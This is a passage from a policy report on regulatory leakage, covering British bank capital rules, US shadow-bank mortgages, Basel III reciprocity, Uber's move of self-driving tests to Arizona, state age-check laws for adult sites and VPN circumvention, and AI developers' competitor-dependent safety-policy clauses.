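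The true leakage rate could be higher than a third, because the calculation leaves out loans made directly from abroad. The estimated fall in regulated lending might also overstate the effect of a rule that applies to every bank. When the FSA raised one bank's requirement, that bank became less competitive against other British banks as well as against foreign branches. Raising the requirement for all banks would remove the disadvantage against other British banks, although the FSA's changes to individual banks' requirements tended to move together.

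Some of the lending may have moved within the same bank. A foreign bank with both a subsidiary and a branch in London could shift a loan from the subsidiary's books to the branch's. *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* (Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up study, found that branches responded about twice as strongly when the higher requirement fell on a subsidiary in their own group. Unrelated branches also gained business, so forcing each foreign bank to choose between a branch and a subsidiary would not have stopped the leakage. The study found no evidence that companies replaced bank loans by selling bonds or shares.

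The structure of a country's banking system affects how easily lending can move. A column published by the World Economic Forum (2015) reports stronger evidence of leakage in countries where foreign banks operate mainly as branches. It also reports that leakage begins soon after regulators act, as one would expect if lenders already have offices and customers in the country.

### Regulation and technology in American mortgages

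In the United States, much of the mortgage business moved from banks to what economists call shadow banks. These lenders, which include ordinary mortgage companies, take no deposits and fall outside much of traditional banking regulation. Their share of new home loans rose from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015, as Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) report in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*.

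Banks faced tighter rules after the financial crisis, and online lenders were making it easier to get a mortgage. To separate the effects of these two changes on shadow banks' growth, the researchers first compared counties where local banks faced different regulatory burdens. The table shows how much more shadow banks grew in counties one standard deviation (a typical difference between counties) more exposed to each burden.

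| Burden on local banks | Extra gain in shadow banks' market share | Extra shadow-bank lending, as a share of all lending in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Need to build up capital ratios | 3.4 points | 3.4% |
| Harsher capital treatment of the right to collect payments on mortgages | 1.9 points | 1.9% |
| Lawsuits over past mortgage business | 2.0 points | 6.5% |
| Replacement of a lax regulator | 1.2 points | 5.2% |

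The last column shows that shadow banks made more loans, so their share did not grow only because banks made fewer. The timing also fits. Shadow banks' share jumped in 2011 in counties exposed to the lax regulator's closure, the year the regulator closed, and in 2013 in counties exposed to the change in the treatment of payment-collection rights, when regulators finalized that rule.

To study the role of technology, the researchers then compared online shadow banks with conventional shadow banks, which faced the same regulation. The online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest on similar loans and still gained customers. Borrowers were apparently paying for convenience, so lower costs alone could not explain the growth.

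Buchak and colleagues built a model of competition between banks, conventional shadow banks and online lenders. When they held regulation and online technology at 2008 levels, shadow banks' market share hardly grew in the model. Tighter regulation alone raised it by about 12 percentage points and better technology alone by about 6, compared with an actual gain of about 20. They therefore attribute roughly 60% of the growth to regulation and 30% to technology. An earlier version of the paper put these figures at 55% and 35%.

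The 60% is a share of the growth in shadow banks' market share, not a leakage rate, and it doesn't measure how much lending banks cut because of regulation. It covers lawsuits and stricter supervision as well as capital rules.

The model's measure of regulation also has a weakness. The researchers assumed that the difference in quality between banks and conventional shadow banks stayed constant after 2008, and they attributed to regulatory burden any loss of bank market share that interest rates couldn't explain. If banks lost customers because they closed branches to save money, the model would count that loss as regulatory burden.

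Sarto and Wang (2023), in *The Secular Decline in Interest Rates and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, found evidence that falling interest rates were one such cause. Banks can usually pay depositors less than the market rate, which gives them cheaper funding than shadow banks. That advantage shrinks as market rates approach zero. Some banks were more exposed to falling rates because of their older mix of loans and deposits. These banks earned less, cut spending on branches and lent less. In counties where they operated, the shadow-bank share grew by about 10% more for each additional percentage point of exposure.

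The result held after Sarto and Wang accounted for local regulatory burdens and online lending. They present falling rates as a cause in addition to regulation. Among exposed banks, those with little capital cut lending the most, which suggests that low rates and capital rules reinforced each other. Still, some of the 60% may be due to interest rates.

Later research also gives capital requirements a smaller role. In Buchak and colleagues' model of how banks and shadow banks respond to each other, changes in capital requirements affected lending much less than disruptions in the market where lenders sell their mortgages. That paper is about the amount of lending and who receives it, so it doesn't directly overturn the earlier breakdown of market-share growth.

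Li, Lu and Zheng (2024) studied substitution using regulatory changes that made lending cheaper for non-banks. Non-banks gained market share, but total mortgage lending didn't change, so their new loans apparently replaced loans that banks would have made. Banks with other lines of business then lent more to small companies, at lower rates. Covered firms may therefore shift freed resources to other uses, which a leakage rate for mortgages alone would not measure.

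### Was the lending that moved riskier?

The British study measured how much lending moved, but not how the loans performed. The American evidence includes defaults. Buchak and colleagues compared similar mortgages made between 2010 and 2013, and found that shadow-bank borrowers were only about 0.02 percentage points more likely to fall at least 60 days behind within two years. They were considerably more likely to repay early, which costs investors future interest but doesn't leave them with an unpaid loan.

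These were all loans bought by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the US government-sponsored companies that guarantee mortgages meeting their standards. The comparison therefore excludes government-insured loans for less creditworthy borrowers, where the shadow-bank share reached about 75% in 2015, and can't be used to tell whether riskier borrowers in that part of the market moved to shadow banks.

How a lender raises money can also make its loans riskier. Banks hold government-insured deposits, which savers have little reason to withdraw in a panic, whereas shadow banks depend on investors who can stop buying their loans. When investors stopped buying subprime mortgages in 2007, many shadow banks went bankrupt or sold themselves to banks. Families then had fewer lenders to choose from, even if their own finances were sound.

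Evidence from corporate lending is similar. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) studies large loans shared among several lenders, using unexpected features of the American version of new international capital rules. Banks with less capital kept less of these loans, especially loans with higher capital requirements, and non-banks took them on. During the 2008 crisis, loans that depended on non-banks with unstable funding were less likely to be renewed, and their prices swung more. Because the crisis came before the new rules, this evidence shows the danger of such funding but doesn't measure the harm from the loans that the rules later moved.

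If lenders outside the rule replace about a third of the lending that banks cut, as in Britain, the added loans would have to be about three times as harmful as the ones they replaced to cancel the benefit. That comparison also leaves out the greater safety of the regulated banks, which have more capital behind each remaining loan. As Aiyar and colleagues point out, a higher requirement can make banks more resilient even if it fails to slow total lending. Leakage undermines a rule more when its aim is to stop households and companies from borrowing too much.

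It is also unclear whether mortgages are better held by banks. Buchak and colleagues note that shadow banks don't fund their lending with insured deposits, so moving mortgages to them may make the banking system more stable. But shadow banks rely heavily on government guarantees for the mortgages they sell, so taxpayers can bear part of the risk.

### Reciprocity under Basel III

Basel III, the international agreement on bank regulation that followed the crisis, includes a remedy for the kind of leakage seen in Britain. Regulators can require banks to hold extra capital, called the countercyclical buffer, during a lending boom and can lift the requirement in a downturn. When one country raises its buffer, foreign regulators apply the same increase to their own banks' lending there, under a principle called reciprocity. Governments could try a similar arrangement for AI agents.

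Suppose Britain sets its buffer at 2% and all other countries leave theirs at zero. A French bank with 30% of its relevant lending in Britain would then need a buffer of 30% × 2%, or 0.6% of its total risk-weighted assets. The French regulator applies the requirement whether the bank lends through a London branch or directly from Paris, so moving a loan from a British subsidiary to a branch no longer avoids the buffer.

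The arrangement covers internationally active banks in member jurisdictions and took full effect on 1 January 2019, according to *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee behind Basel III. The EU made reciprocity automatic from 2016. The BIS framework doesn't treat the buffer as a minimum requirement, so banks can use it to absorb losses, but those whose capital falls into the buffer face limits on dividends and other payouts.

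Mandatory reciprocity applies only up to 2.5%, so if a country sets a higher buffer, other countries don't have to match the excess. It also doesn't cover the bank-by-bank requirements in the British study, so a regulator that used them today could still lose lending to foreign branches. Nor does it cover American mortgage companies, because they aren't banks.

Regulators can apply a capital buffer to one type of lending, such as mortgages, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) includes guidance on this. Reciprocity is voluntary under the BIS principles for these sectoral buffers. The ECB (2019) examined the case for making it mandatory in Europe, so that domestic and foreign banks would compete under the same requirement.

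Some rules don't depend on foreign regulators because they apply to the loan instead of the lender. *Regulatory arbitrage in action*, a Bank of England paper, gives the example of a limit on a mortgage's size relative to the home's value. Such a limit usually applies to every mortgage sold in the country, so a borrower gains less by going to a foreign bank.

The evidence for reciprocity comes largely from models and from studies of leakage without it. Aiyar and colleagues measured leakage through branches and expected reciprocity to eliminate it, which would make capital requirements more effective at controlling total lending. Their prediction is reasonable for the loans that reciprocity covers, but they couldn't test it because their study ended before the reciprocity system began.

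Reciprocity also leaves countries competing for a limited supply of bank capital. In the model in *The Cross-border Effects of Bank Capital Regulation*, a higher requirement in one country can draw capital in from other countries, because banks need more of it for each loan there, or drive capital out, because banks may make fewer loans there. National regulators have little reason to consider the effects on other countries, so they are likely to set the countercyclical buffer higher in normal times and lower in bad times than they would if they chose together.

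## Self-driving cars: Uber's move from California to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber put its self-driving test cars on a truck in California and sent them to Arizona, where it needed no permit to test them. Fifteen months later, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the studies of carbon pricing and bank lending, which follow many companies, this single case can't be used to estimate how much activity moved. But a self-driving car is more like an AI agent than a steel mill or a mortgage is, because software controls it while a person watches, ready to take over.

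### Eight days in December

Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on 14 December 2016 without the testing permit that California required. That day, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the service illegal in a letter, reproduced in full in Quartz's *California's DMV says Uber "must cease" operating its self-driving cars* (2016). Twenty other companies already had permits, covering 130 test vehicles.

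Uber argued that California's autonomous vehicle law didn't cover its cars. The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring it, and Uber's cars still needed a person in the driver's seat. Robohub's legal analysis *Uber must follow California's laws* (2016) called the argument "textually plausible but contextually untenable". The state's testing rules required a driver who controlled the car or actively monitored it (reproduced in Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California*, 2014). If needing a monitor put a car outside the law, the rules would have covered almost none of the tests that California wrote them for. A company could make the same argument about a law that defines AI agents by their ability to act without supervision.

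Two days later, state lawyers sent a letter threatening to take Uber to court (Neri and Tigno, 2016, *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*). Uber kept driving until 21 December, when the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. The DMV promised to speed up a permit application, according to KQED's *Uber to State*, but Thanawala (2016) reported in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* that Uber did not plan to apply. The cars left for Arizona the next morning, an Uber spokesperson told Kokalitcheva (2016, *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*).

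The permit fee for Uber's 16 cars would have been only $200 ($150 for the first ten and $50 for up to ten more), though Uber also needed $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet* suggested that the cars could be back on the road within 72 hours. Uber may have objected more to the principle, or to reporting how often its system disengaged, than to the expense. A company can leave a state over an inexpensive rule if it disputes that the rule applies to it.

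Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had promoted his state to Uber during the dispute. "Arizona welcomes Uber self-driving cars with open arms and wide open roads," he said in a statement quoted in WGBH's *Arizona governor helped make state wild west for driverless cars* (2018). He contrasted this with California's bureaucracy and regulation. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) gave the lack of special permits as one reason the state was ideal for testing, and said the department hoped more companies would come.

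### What each state required

Ducey had signed an executive order on self-driving cars in August 2015. Its only requirement for how they operated was that someone be able to direct the car's movement if necessary, from inside the car or elsewhere, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the crash report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency.

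| | California | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A testing permit from the DMV | Ordinary vehicle registration |
| Person in charge | A trained driver in the driver's seat, controlling or actively monitoring the car | Someone inside or outside the car who could direct it if necessary |
| Earlier testing | Tests in controlled conditions similar to the planned roads | No requirement |
| Insurance | $5 million in insurance, a bond or self-insurance | Nothing extra for self-driving cars |
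| Reports | Collisions, and a yearly account of how often the automated system disengaged | No requirement |
| State review | The DMV could ask for more information or refuse a permit | No application to review |

Arizona had a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee, but the transport department described the committee's job as working with companies to create "the most supportive environment possible" while promoting public safety. A second executive order, on 1 March 2018, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement that they met some basic conditions. The state had no process for checking these statements. Companies that kept a person in the car, as Uber did, had to obey only existing law.

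California's rules were stricter, but they also relied heavily on the companies. Each company trained its own test drivers, certified them as competent, and decided whether its earlier tests showed a car was safe enough for public roads.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber Volvo was driving itself at about 45 mph on a road with streetlights. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

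The software never recognized her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later settled on "bicycle". Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

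The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that false alarms would not cause violent stops. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

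The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but independent track tests also suggested that the standard system would have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

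The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to be the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

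The investigators also blamed automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had made the problem worse about five months earlier by cutting the operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

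The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's "insufficient oversight" of testing.

### Would California's rules have prevented the death?

The NTSB's finding about Arizona supports the view that lax rules contributed to the crash, but it doesn't show that California's rules would have prevented it. Most of those rules dealt with things that didn't go wrong in Tempe. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, and the investigators ruled out her licence, experience and knowledge of the system as factors. California would also have allowed a single test driver in the car. Insurance pays for harm only after it happens, and disengagement counts wouldn't have revealed that an operator was watching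 television.

The rule on earlier testing was the one most likely to have helped. A company that took it seriously would have tested its software on people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber used motorized dummies to train its operators for such crossings, but its software did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Under California's rules, Uber itself would have judged whether its tests were good enough.

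Uber later obtained a California permit, and at the time of the Tempe crash it was testing in five places, including San Francisco. The rest of its 2017 Volvo fleet used the same system as the car in Tempe, so California had probably allowed cars with the same braking design on its streets.

The NTSB recommended that Arizona require each company to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts evaluate it before the state issues a permit. This review might have made more difference than California's conditions for testing with an operator, which, as the NTSB described them, didn't include such a plan. The experts could have asked why Uber had removed the second operator and how often anyone watched the recordings. The NTSB also noted in 2019 that no comprehensive study had examined whether state testing rules improved safety.

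One death is also too few to settle the question statistically. Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. With so few serious crashes, a difference between two states could easily be due to chance.

The move itself added danger (a k above 1 in the earlier formula) only if Uber tested more dangerously in Arizona than it had in San Francisco without a permit. It may have, since Arizona required less and Uber tested there at up to 45 mph. But the faults investigators found were in Uber's software and management, which it could have taken to any state.

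### How much testing moved

The case shows that testing of an autonomous machine can move quickly. Uber's cars left for Arizona within a day of losing their registrations, and the company expected to expand its testing there within weeks. A developer of AI agents would have even less equipment to transport if it moved its testing.

Uber's move also shows one government seeking an activity that another had restricted. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, told reporters that companies were "fleeing California", according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Uber decision could have big impact on Arizona*. To win Uber's cars, Arizona advertised an order that was already 16 months old rather than loosening its rules, so the episode is weaker evidence of regulatory competition than it first appears. California kept its permit requirement, and in April 2018 it added stricter conditions for cars with nobody inside.

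Ducey's claim about other companies doesn't fit the figures. Twenty companies had California permits when Uber left, and California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) counted 23 manufacturers testing there the following March. By January 2019 the state had approved 62 permits for testing with a driver. A permit doesn't show how much a company drives, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with companies leaving en masse. Uber's 16 cars were also few compared with the 130 California had already approved.

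Some testing would have gone to Arizona anyway. Self-driving cars were already operating there in October 2016, according to ADOT's *Self-Driving Vehicles*. Uber had also announced a partnership with the University of Arizona the year before it moved its cars. By the time of the crash, Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators at its Tempe centre, but it might have built a large operation in Arizona even if California had never objected.

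These figures aren't enough to calculate a leakage rate. For the last days of 2016, the rate for Uber's own fleet looks close to 100%, because the cars that left California went to Arizona. Once Uber resumed testing in California, the drop in testing there, which is the rate's denominator, became smaller and may have disappeared. A useful estimate would need the miles driven in each state by many companies, before and after the rules changed.

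### What changed after the crash

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day. On 26 March 2018 Ducey ordered the transport department to suspend Uber's testing in Arizona, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car had two operators and a camera that sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber had also removed the one-second delay and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. When Uber simulated the crash with its newer software, the simulated car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

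Arizona suspended Uber's testing but did not change the state's testing rules. The NTSB found that, as of November 2019, any other developer could still test there as Uber had.

Pennsylvania responded differently. It had no guidance for self-driving tests when Uber was operating in Pittsburgh before the crash. In July 2018 it began asking companies to submit a plan for dealing with tired or inattentive operators and, for tests above 25 mph, to provide either a second operator or enhanced training. Permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied for one. State officials said companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval.

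The federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments but didn't evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had California permits. The NTSB recommended that the agency require the assessments and review them.

California has since written more demanding rules. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* describes a safety case, in which a company argues, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Much of the safety case applies to tests with or without a driver. The company has to describe how it manages safety under the four headings the NTSB recommended to Uber: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. It also has to explain how it integrated its system into the vehicle, which may include any effect on the car's original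 safety features, such as the emergency braking that Uber switched off.

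## Age checks on adult websites: how users of an online service responded

Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws requiring pornography websites to check that their visitors are at least 18. Pornhub, the most visited of these sites, blocked users in 23 of those states. The second and third largest video sites, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating from the Czech Republic without checks. A Texan blocked from Pornhub could open XVideos in seconds, or hide his location and keep using Pornhub.

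People can switch AI agents almost as easily as these viewers can switch websites, so the viewers are a better guide to how the customer in the payments example would behave than a steelmaker or a mortgage borrower is. Researchers also recorded how long people spent on each site, which makes it possible to distinguish viewing that moved elsewhere from viewing that people hid.

### Which sites complied

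Louisiana's law took effect first, on 1 January 2023, and most other states copied it. These laws generally apply to sites where at least a third of the content is pornographic. A site can check a visitor's age with, for example, a government ID or an outside verification service. In Louisiana, a site that doesn't check ages can face penalties of up to $5,000 a day.

Pornhub stayed open in Louisiana, where it used an outside service to check ages, and in Ohio, where it argued that the state's law doesn't apply to it. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) suggest in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* that Pornhub blocked users in the other states because it was famous and had already faced a scandal over child abuse material, while its rivals counted on states finding it hard to sue a foreign company. But Pornhub's owner, Aylo, is based in Canada, so being foreign doesn't fully explain why the rivals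 ignored the laws.

A site that asks for identification will probably lose many visitors. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (2026), Lin, Zhang and colleagues told 1,635 adults that they had to prove their age before watching film clips with adult themes. Almost everyone (99%) ticked a box saying they were old enough, and 86% accepted a check based on their email address. Only 51% let software estimate their age from their face, and 23% to 27% photographed a government ID. Promising to delete the data made no significant difference. The participants did not know the service and had little at stake, so people might accept more from a site they already use.

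Many smaller sites also ignored the laws. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* surveyed the million most popular websites in August 2025, using visits from Texas, Georgia and New York. In Texas and Georgia, it detected age-check services on fewer than 15% of self-labelled adult sites. The share of sites complying is probably higher, because the software could miss a check that appears only at login, and a site that blocks a whole state doesn't need one.

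The researchers also found age-check services on more than 500 sites in New York, which had no such law. Most of these sites appeared to fall under other states' laws, so their owners had apparently extended the checks to places that didn't require them, a possible case of negative leakage.

### Where the viewing time went

Brown and colleagues used browsing records from Comscore, a company that measures internet audiences. Its panel members install software that logs the sites they visit and how long they stay. The records cover about 550,000 computers and mobile devices from January 2022 to December 2024.

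Many people hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server somewhere else. A viewer in Dallas might then appear to Pornhub to be in Chicago. Comscore still records the visit and counts the viewer as a Texan, because its software runs on the viewer's device.

The researchers used difference-in-differences. They measured how viewing changed in a state after Pornhub closed there, and subtracted the change over the same weeks in states where it was still open. If viewing fell by three minutes where Pornhub had closed and by one minute where it hadn't, they would attribute two minutes of the fall to the restrictions. Fifteen states in the study restricted access at various dates over almost two years, so a single national event is unlikely to explain the results. The comparison group also avoids a problem described earlier, because a Texan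 who switches to XVideos doesn't add to the viewing time of anyone in New York.

Before the restrictions, the average device in the affected states spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 largest adult sites. This average is low partly because two thirds of the devices in the sample never visited an adult site. The table shows what had happened to that time by the second month.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Out of every 100 hours, rounded |
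|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | 50 |
| It continued on sites that restricted access | 1.41 | 30 |
| It moved to sites that never restricted access | 0.49 | 10 |
| It ended | 0.49 | 10 |

Brown and colleagues attribute the 30 hours still spent on restricted sites to VPNs. Almost all of the time that moved to other sites went to XVideos and XNXX, and they found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25.

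### Two leakage rates from the same data

Suppose a state official can see only the traffic that openly comes from the state. To that official, the complying sites seem to have lost all 50 of their hours. Of those 50 hours, 10 moved to other sites and 30 continued in hiding, so 40 persisted:

(10 + 30) / 50 = 80%.

But a Texan who watches Pornhub through a VPN is still using Pornhub. If those 30 hours count as time on the complying sites, the sites lost only 20 hours, of which 10 moved to their rivals:

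10 / 20 = 50%.

The second figure is the leakage rate as defined at the start, while the 80% includes both leakage and circumvention. Both figures describe the same behaviour, so the claims that 80% of viewing escaped the laws and that half of it leaked could both be correct.

Forcing XVideos to check ages would affect the 10 hours that moved there, but not the 30 hours that people hid. Neither rate includes the biggest gap in the laws, the 50 hours that were on non-complying sites all along. If every large site had restricted access and 60% of viewing had continued anyway, as it did on the complying sites, about 40 of every 100 hours would have ended instead of 10. The actual number would probably be lower than 40, because viewers with no open site left would have more reason to get a VPN.

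The estimate of hidden viewing is also somewhat uncertain. Time on Pornhub fell from 1.40 minutes to 0.64, a drop of 54%. By subtraction, the other complying sites kept about 0.77 of their 0.99 minutes, more than half of all the time Brown and colleagues attribute to VPNs. Some of those sites let users in after an age check, so part of this viewing may have been legal. The researchers also relied partly on a check of the sites in May 2026, so they may have counted some sites as complying that had not yet restricted access when the data ended in 2024.

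VPN use is a more convincing explanation for the remaining time on Pornhub, since users in most of the states in the study had no legal way to access the site. But some of that time came from Louisiana users who passed the age check or from people who saw only the notice that the site was closed. The reason people were still on the complying sites affects the 80% figure but not the 50% leakage rate.

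### Whether the laws reduced harm

If harm is proportional to viewing time and hidden viewing is as harmful as before, harm falls from 100 units to 90. The 10 hours that moved would have to become twice as harmful to cancel that reduction. Those hours could be somewhat more harmful, because Pornhub had removed all its unverified videos after the earlier scandal, but Brown and colleagues didn't compare the sites' content.

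This calculation isn't enough to judge whether the laws worked, because they are meant to protect children and everyone in the panel was an adult. When an adult gives up legal viewing because of an age check, the law has arguably burdened that person without protecting a child.

The indirect evidence about minors is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of the younger group used VPNs, and teenagers may behave similarly. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without, which could mean that children using a family computer watched less. Total viewing fell by 15% or less in every group the researchers examined.

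The panel also doesn't record private browsing, such as Chrome's Incognito mode. A private window doesn't hide a user's location, so it can't get around a state block, and the researchers found no sign that people switched to other privacy tools when the laws took effect. Still, people who browse privately may be more willing than others to use a VPN. The sample is mostly desktop computers, although people watch more pornography on their phones.

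The study follows each state for only about two months after the restrictions began. Total viewing across all adult sites fell by 0.21 minutes a week in the first month and 0.50 in the second, so the reduction was more than a brief interruption while people looked for alternatives. But more people could have found alternatives after the study ended.

### Why search data measure less

Earlier research used Google searches. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared each state that adopted a law with a statistical stand-in built from states that had not. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%. A different version of the preprint put the fall for Pornhub at 46.6% and the rise for VPNs at 34.2%, so the VPN estimate in particular depends on the method of analysis.

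The 51% fall in searches for Pornhub and the 48% rise for XVideos don't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos, and they can't be used to calculate a leakage rate. The percentages have different starting points, and Google reports searches for each term on a separate scale from 0 to 100. A 48% rise for a small site can be far fewer visits than a 51% fall for a large one.

Searches may also rise more than viewing, because someone who used to type Pornhub's address directly has to search for a replacement when it closes. This may be why searches for XVideos rose by 48% while time spent there rose by only about 33% in the Comscore data. It could also explain why searches for "porn" rose by 4.3% in the March 2025 preprint by Lang and colleagues even though total viewing fell in Brown and colleagues' study. Searches for Pornhub fell by about as much as viewing time, which fell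 by 54%.

VPN use is especially hard to study with search data. Google uses the user's internet address to work out where a search comes from, so a search by a Texan with a VPN may be counted in another state. One search for a VPN can also lead to months of hidden viewing, or to none. An analysis for the Phoenix Center found that VPN searches jumped by 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks, which shows interest in VPNs but not how much people used them.

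Lang and colleagues concluded that people adapted mainly by moving to sites without age checks, but the Comscore browsing records suggest that hidden viewing was the larger response. Even if only the 0.64 minutes left on Pornhub count as hidden viewing, they exceed the 0.49 minutes that moved to other sites. The search data correctly showed the direction of each change, and Lang and colleagues found that searches for the two sites tracked visits fairly closely, but only the browsing records could show which response was larger.

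### Enforcement against foreign sites

The Comscore data end in 2024, before most of the legal action against sites that ignored the laws. Some sites gave in quickly. Chaturbate's owner, for example, added age checks within days of Texas suing it and agreed to pay $675,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Porn Site Must Pay Texas $675,000 Fine Over Age-Check Failure* (2024).

XVideos and XNXX did not comply with the age-check laws. In April 2025 the Florida Attorney General's Office wrote to two companies involved in running pornography sites, but they changed nothing. In August it sued the owners of XVideos and XNXX and, according to Orlando Weekly, asked the court to make them give up the sites' domain names. Brown and colleagues still classed both sites as non-complying in May 2026, more than three years after Louisiana's law took effect, so the lawsuit had not yet closed the largest gap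 in the laws.

Texas has since found a way to act against a company that won't come to court. The owner of another site, Motherless, ignored a lawsuit and the judgment that followed, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas court orders porn site to pay $9M bond* (2026). A judge then ordered Verisign, the registry that controls the site's domain name, to lock it. The company can get the name back if it posts a $9.14 million bond and checks the ages of its Texas users, according to McGrady's *Texas AG 'Locks' Motherless.com Domain Over AV Non-Compliance* (2026). Verisign is an American company, so Texas didn't need a foreign government's help. But the lock also affects people outside Texas, where the state's law doesn't apply.

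Private lawsuits have been less successful. In June 2026 a federal judge in Kansas dismissed a case against the Spanish owner of SuperPorn because the court had no jurisdiction over the company, according to McGrady's *Federal Court Dismisses NCOSE AV Lawsuit Filed in Kansas* (2026).

European authorities may have more influence over the Czech sites. In June 2026, the EU's highest court ruled that France can impose age checks, case by case, on sites based in other member states (McGrady, 2026, *European Court Allows France's AV Checks on Foreign Porn Sites*). The owners of XVideos and XNXX had brought the challenge. If they have to build an age-check system for France, using it in Texas as well would cost them less.

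None of this would stop people from using VPNs. Indiana sued Aylo after state investigators reached Pornhub through a Chicago address, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2026. He ruled that a site has no duty to defeat VPNs if it blocks the users it can identify as being in Indiana, according to XBIZ's *Aylo Defeats Indiana Lawsuit Over VPN Use to Bypass Age Verification* (2026). Utah had explicitly made sites liable for minors who hide their location, but a federal court has temporarily blocked that provision as probably unconstitutional.

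Aylo wants phones and computers to verify a user's age once and pass the result to every adult site. Brown and colleagues think this could reduce the use of VPNs to evade age checks, because the device would send the same result wherever the user appeared to be. But a site that ignores the law could also ignore the result.

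## AI companies' safety policies: clauses that depend on what competitors do

AI developers fear that their own safety rules will lose them customers and slow their progress, much as Pornhub lost viewers to sites that ignored the age-check laws. Each of these voluntary policies binds only the company that wrote it, so each is a case of partial coverage. Some let the company weaken its safeguards, or delay stronger ones, if its competitors are less careful.

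Thirteen organisations had published such policies by October 2025. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six refer to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI models, or the company's own previous model. If the baseline is a competitor's dangerous model, a company can argue that its own equally dangerous model adds very little risk. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

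### The argument that restraint leaks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its reasoning in the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The argument has four steps:

1. The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do.
2. A developer that pauses to make its models safer, while others carry on, falls behind.
3. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace.
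4. One company's restraint may therefore fail to make the world safer, and could make it less safe.

Each company's choices matter, even though total risk depends on everyone. A developer with a third of all users decides how safe a third of AI use is, whatever its competitors do.

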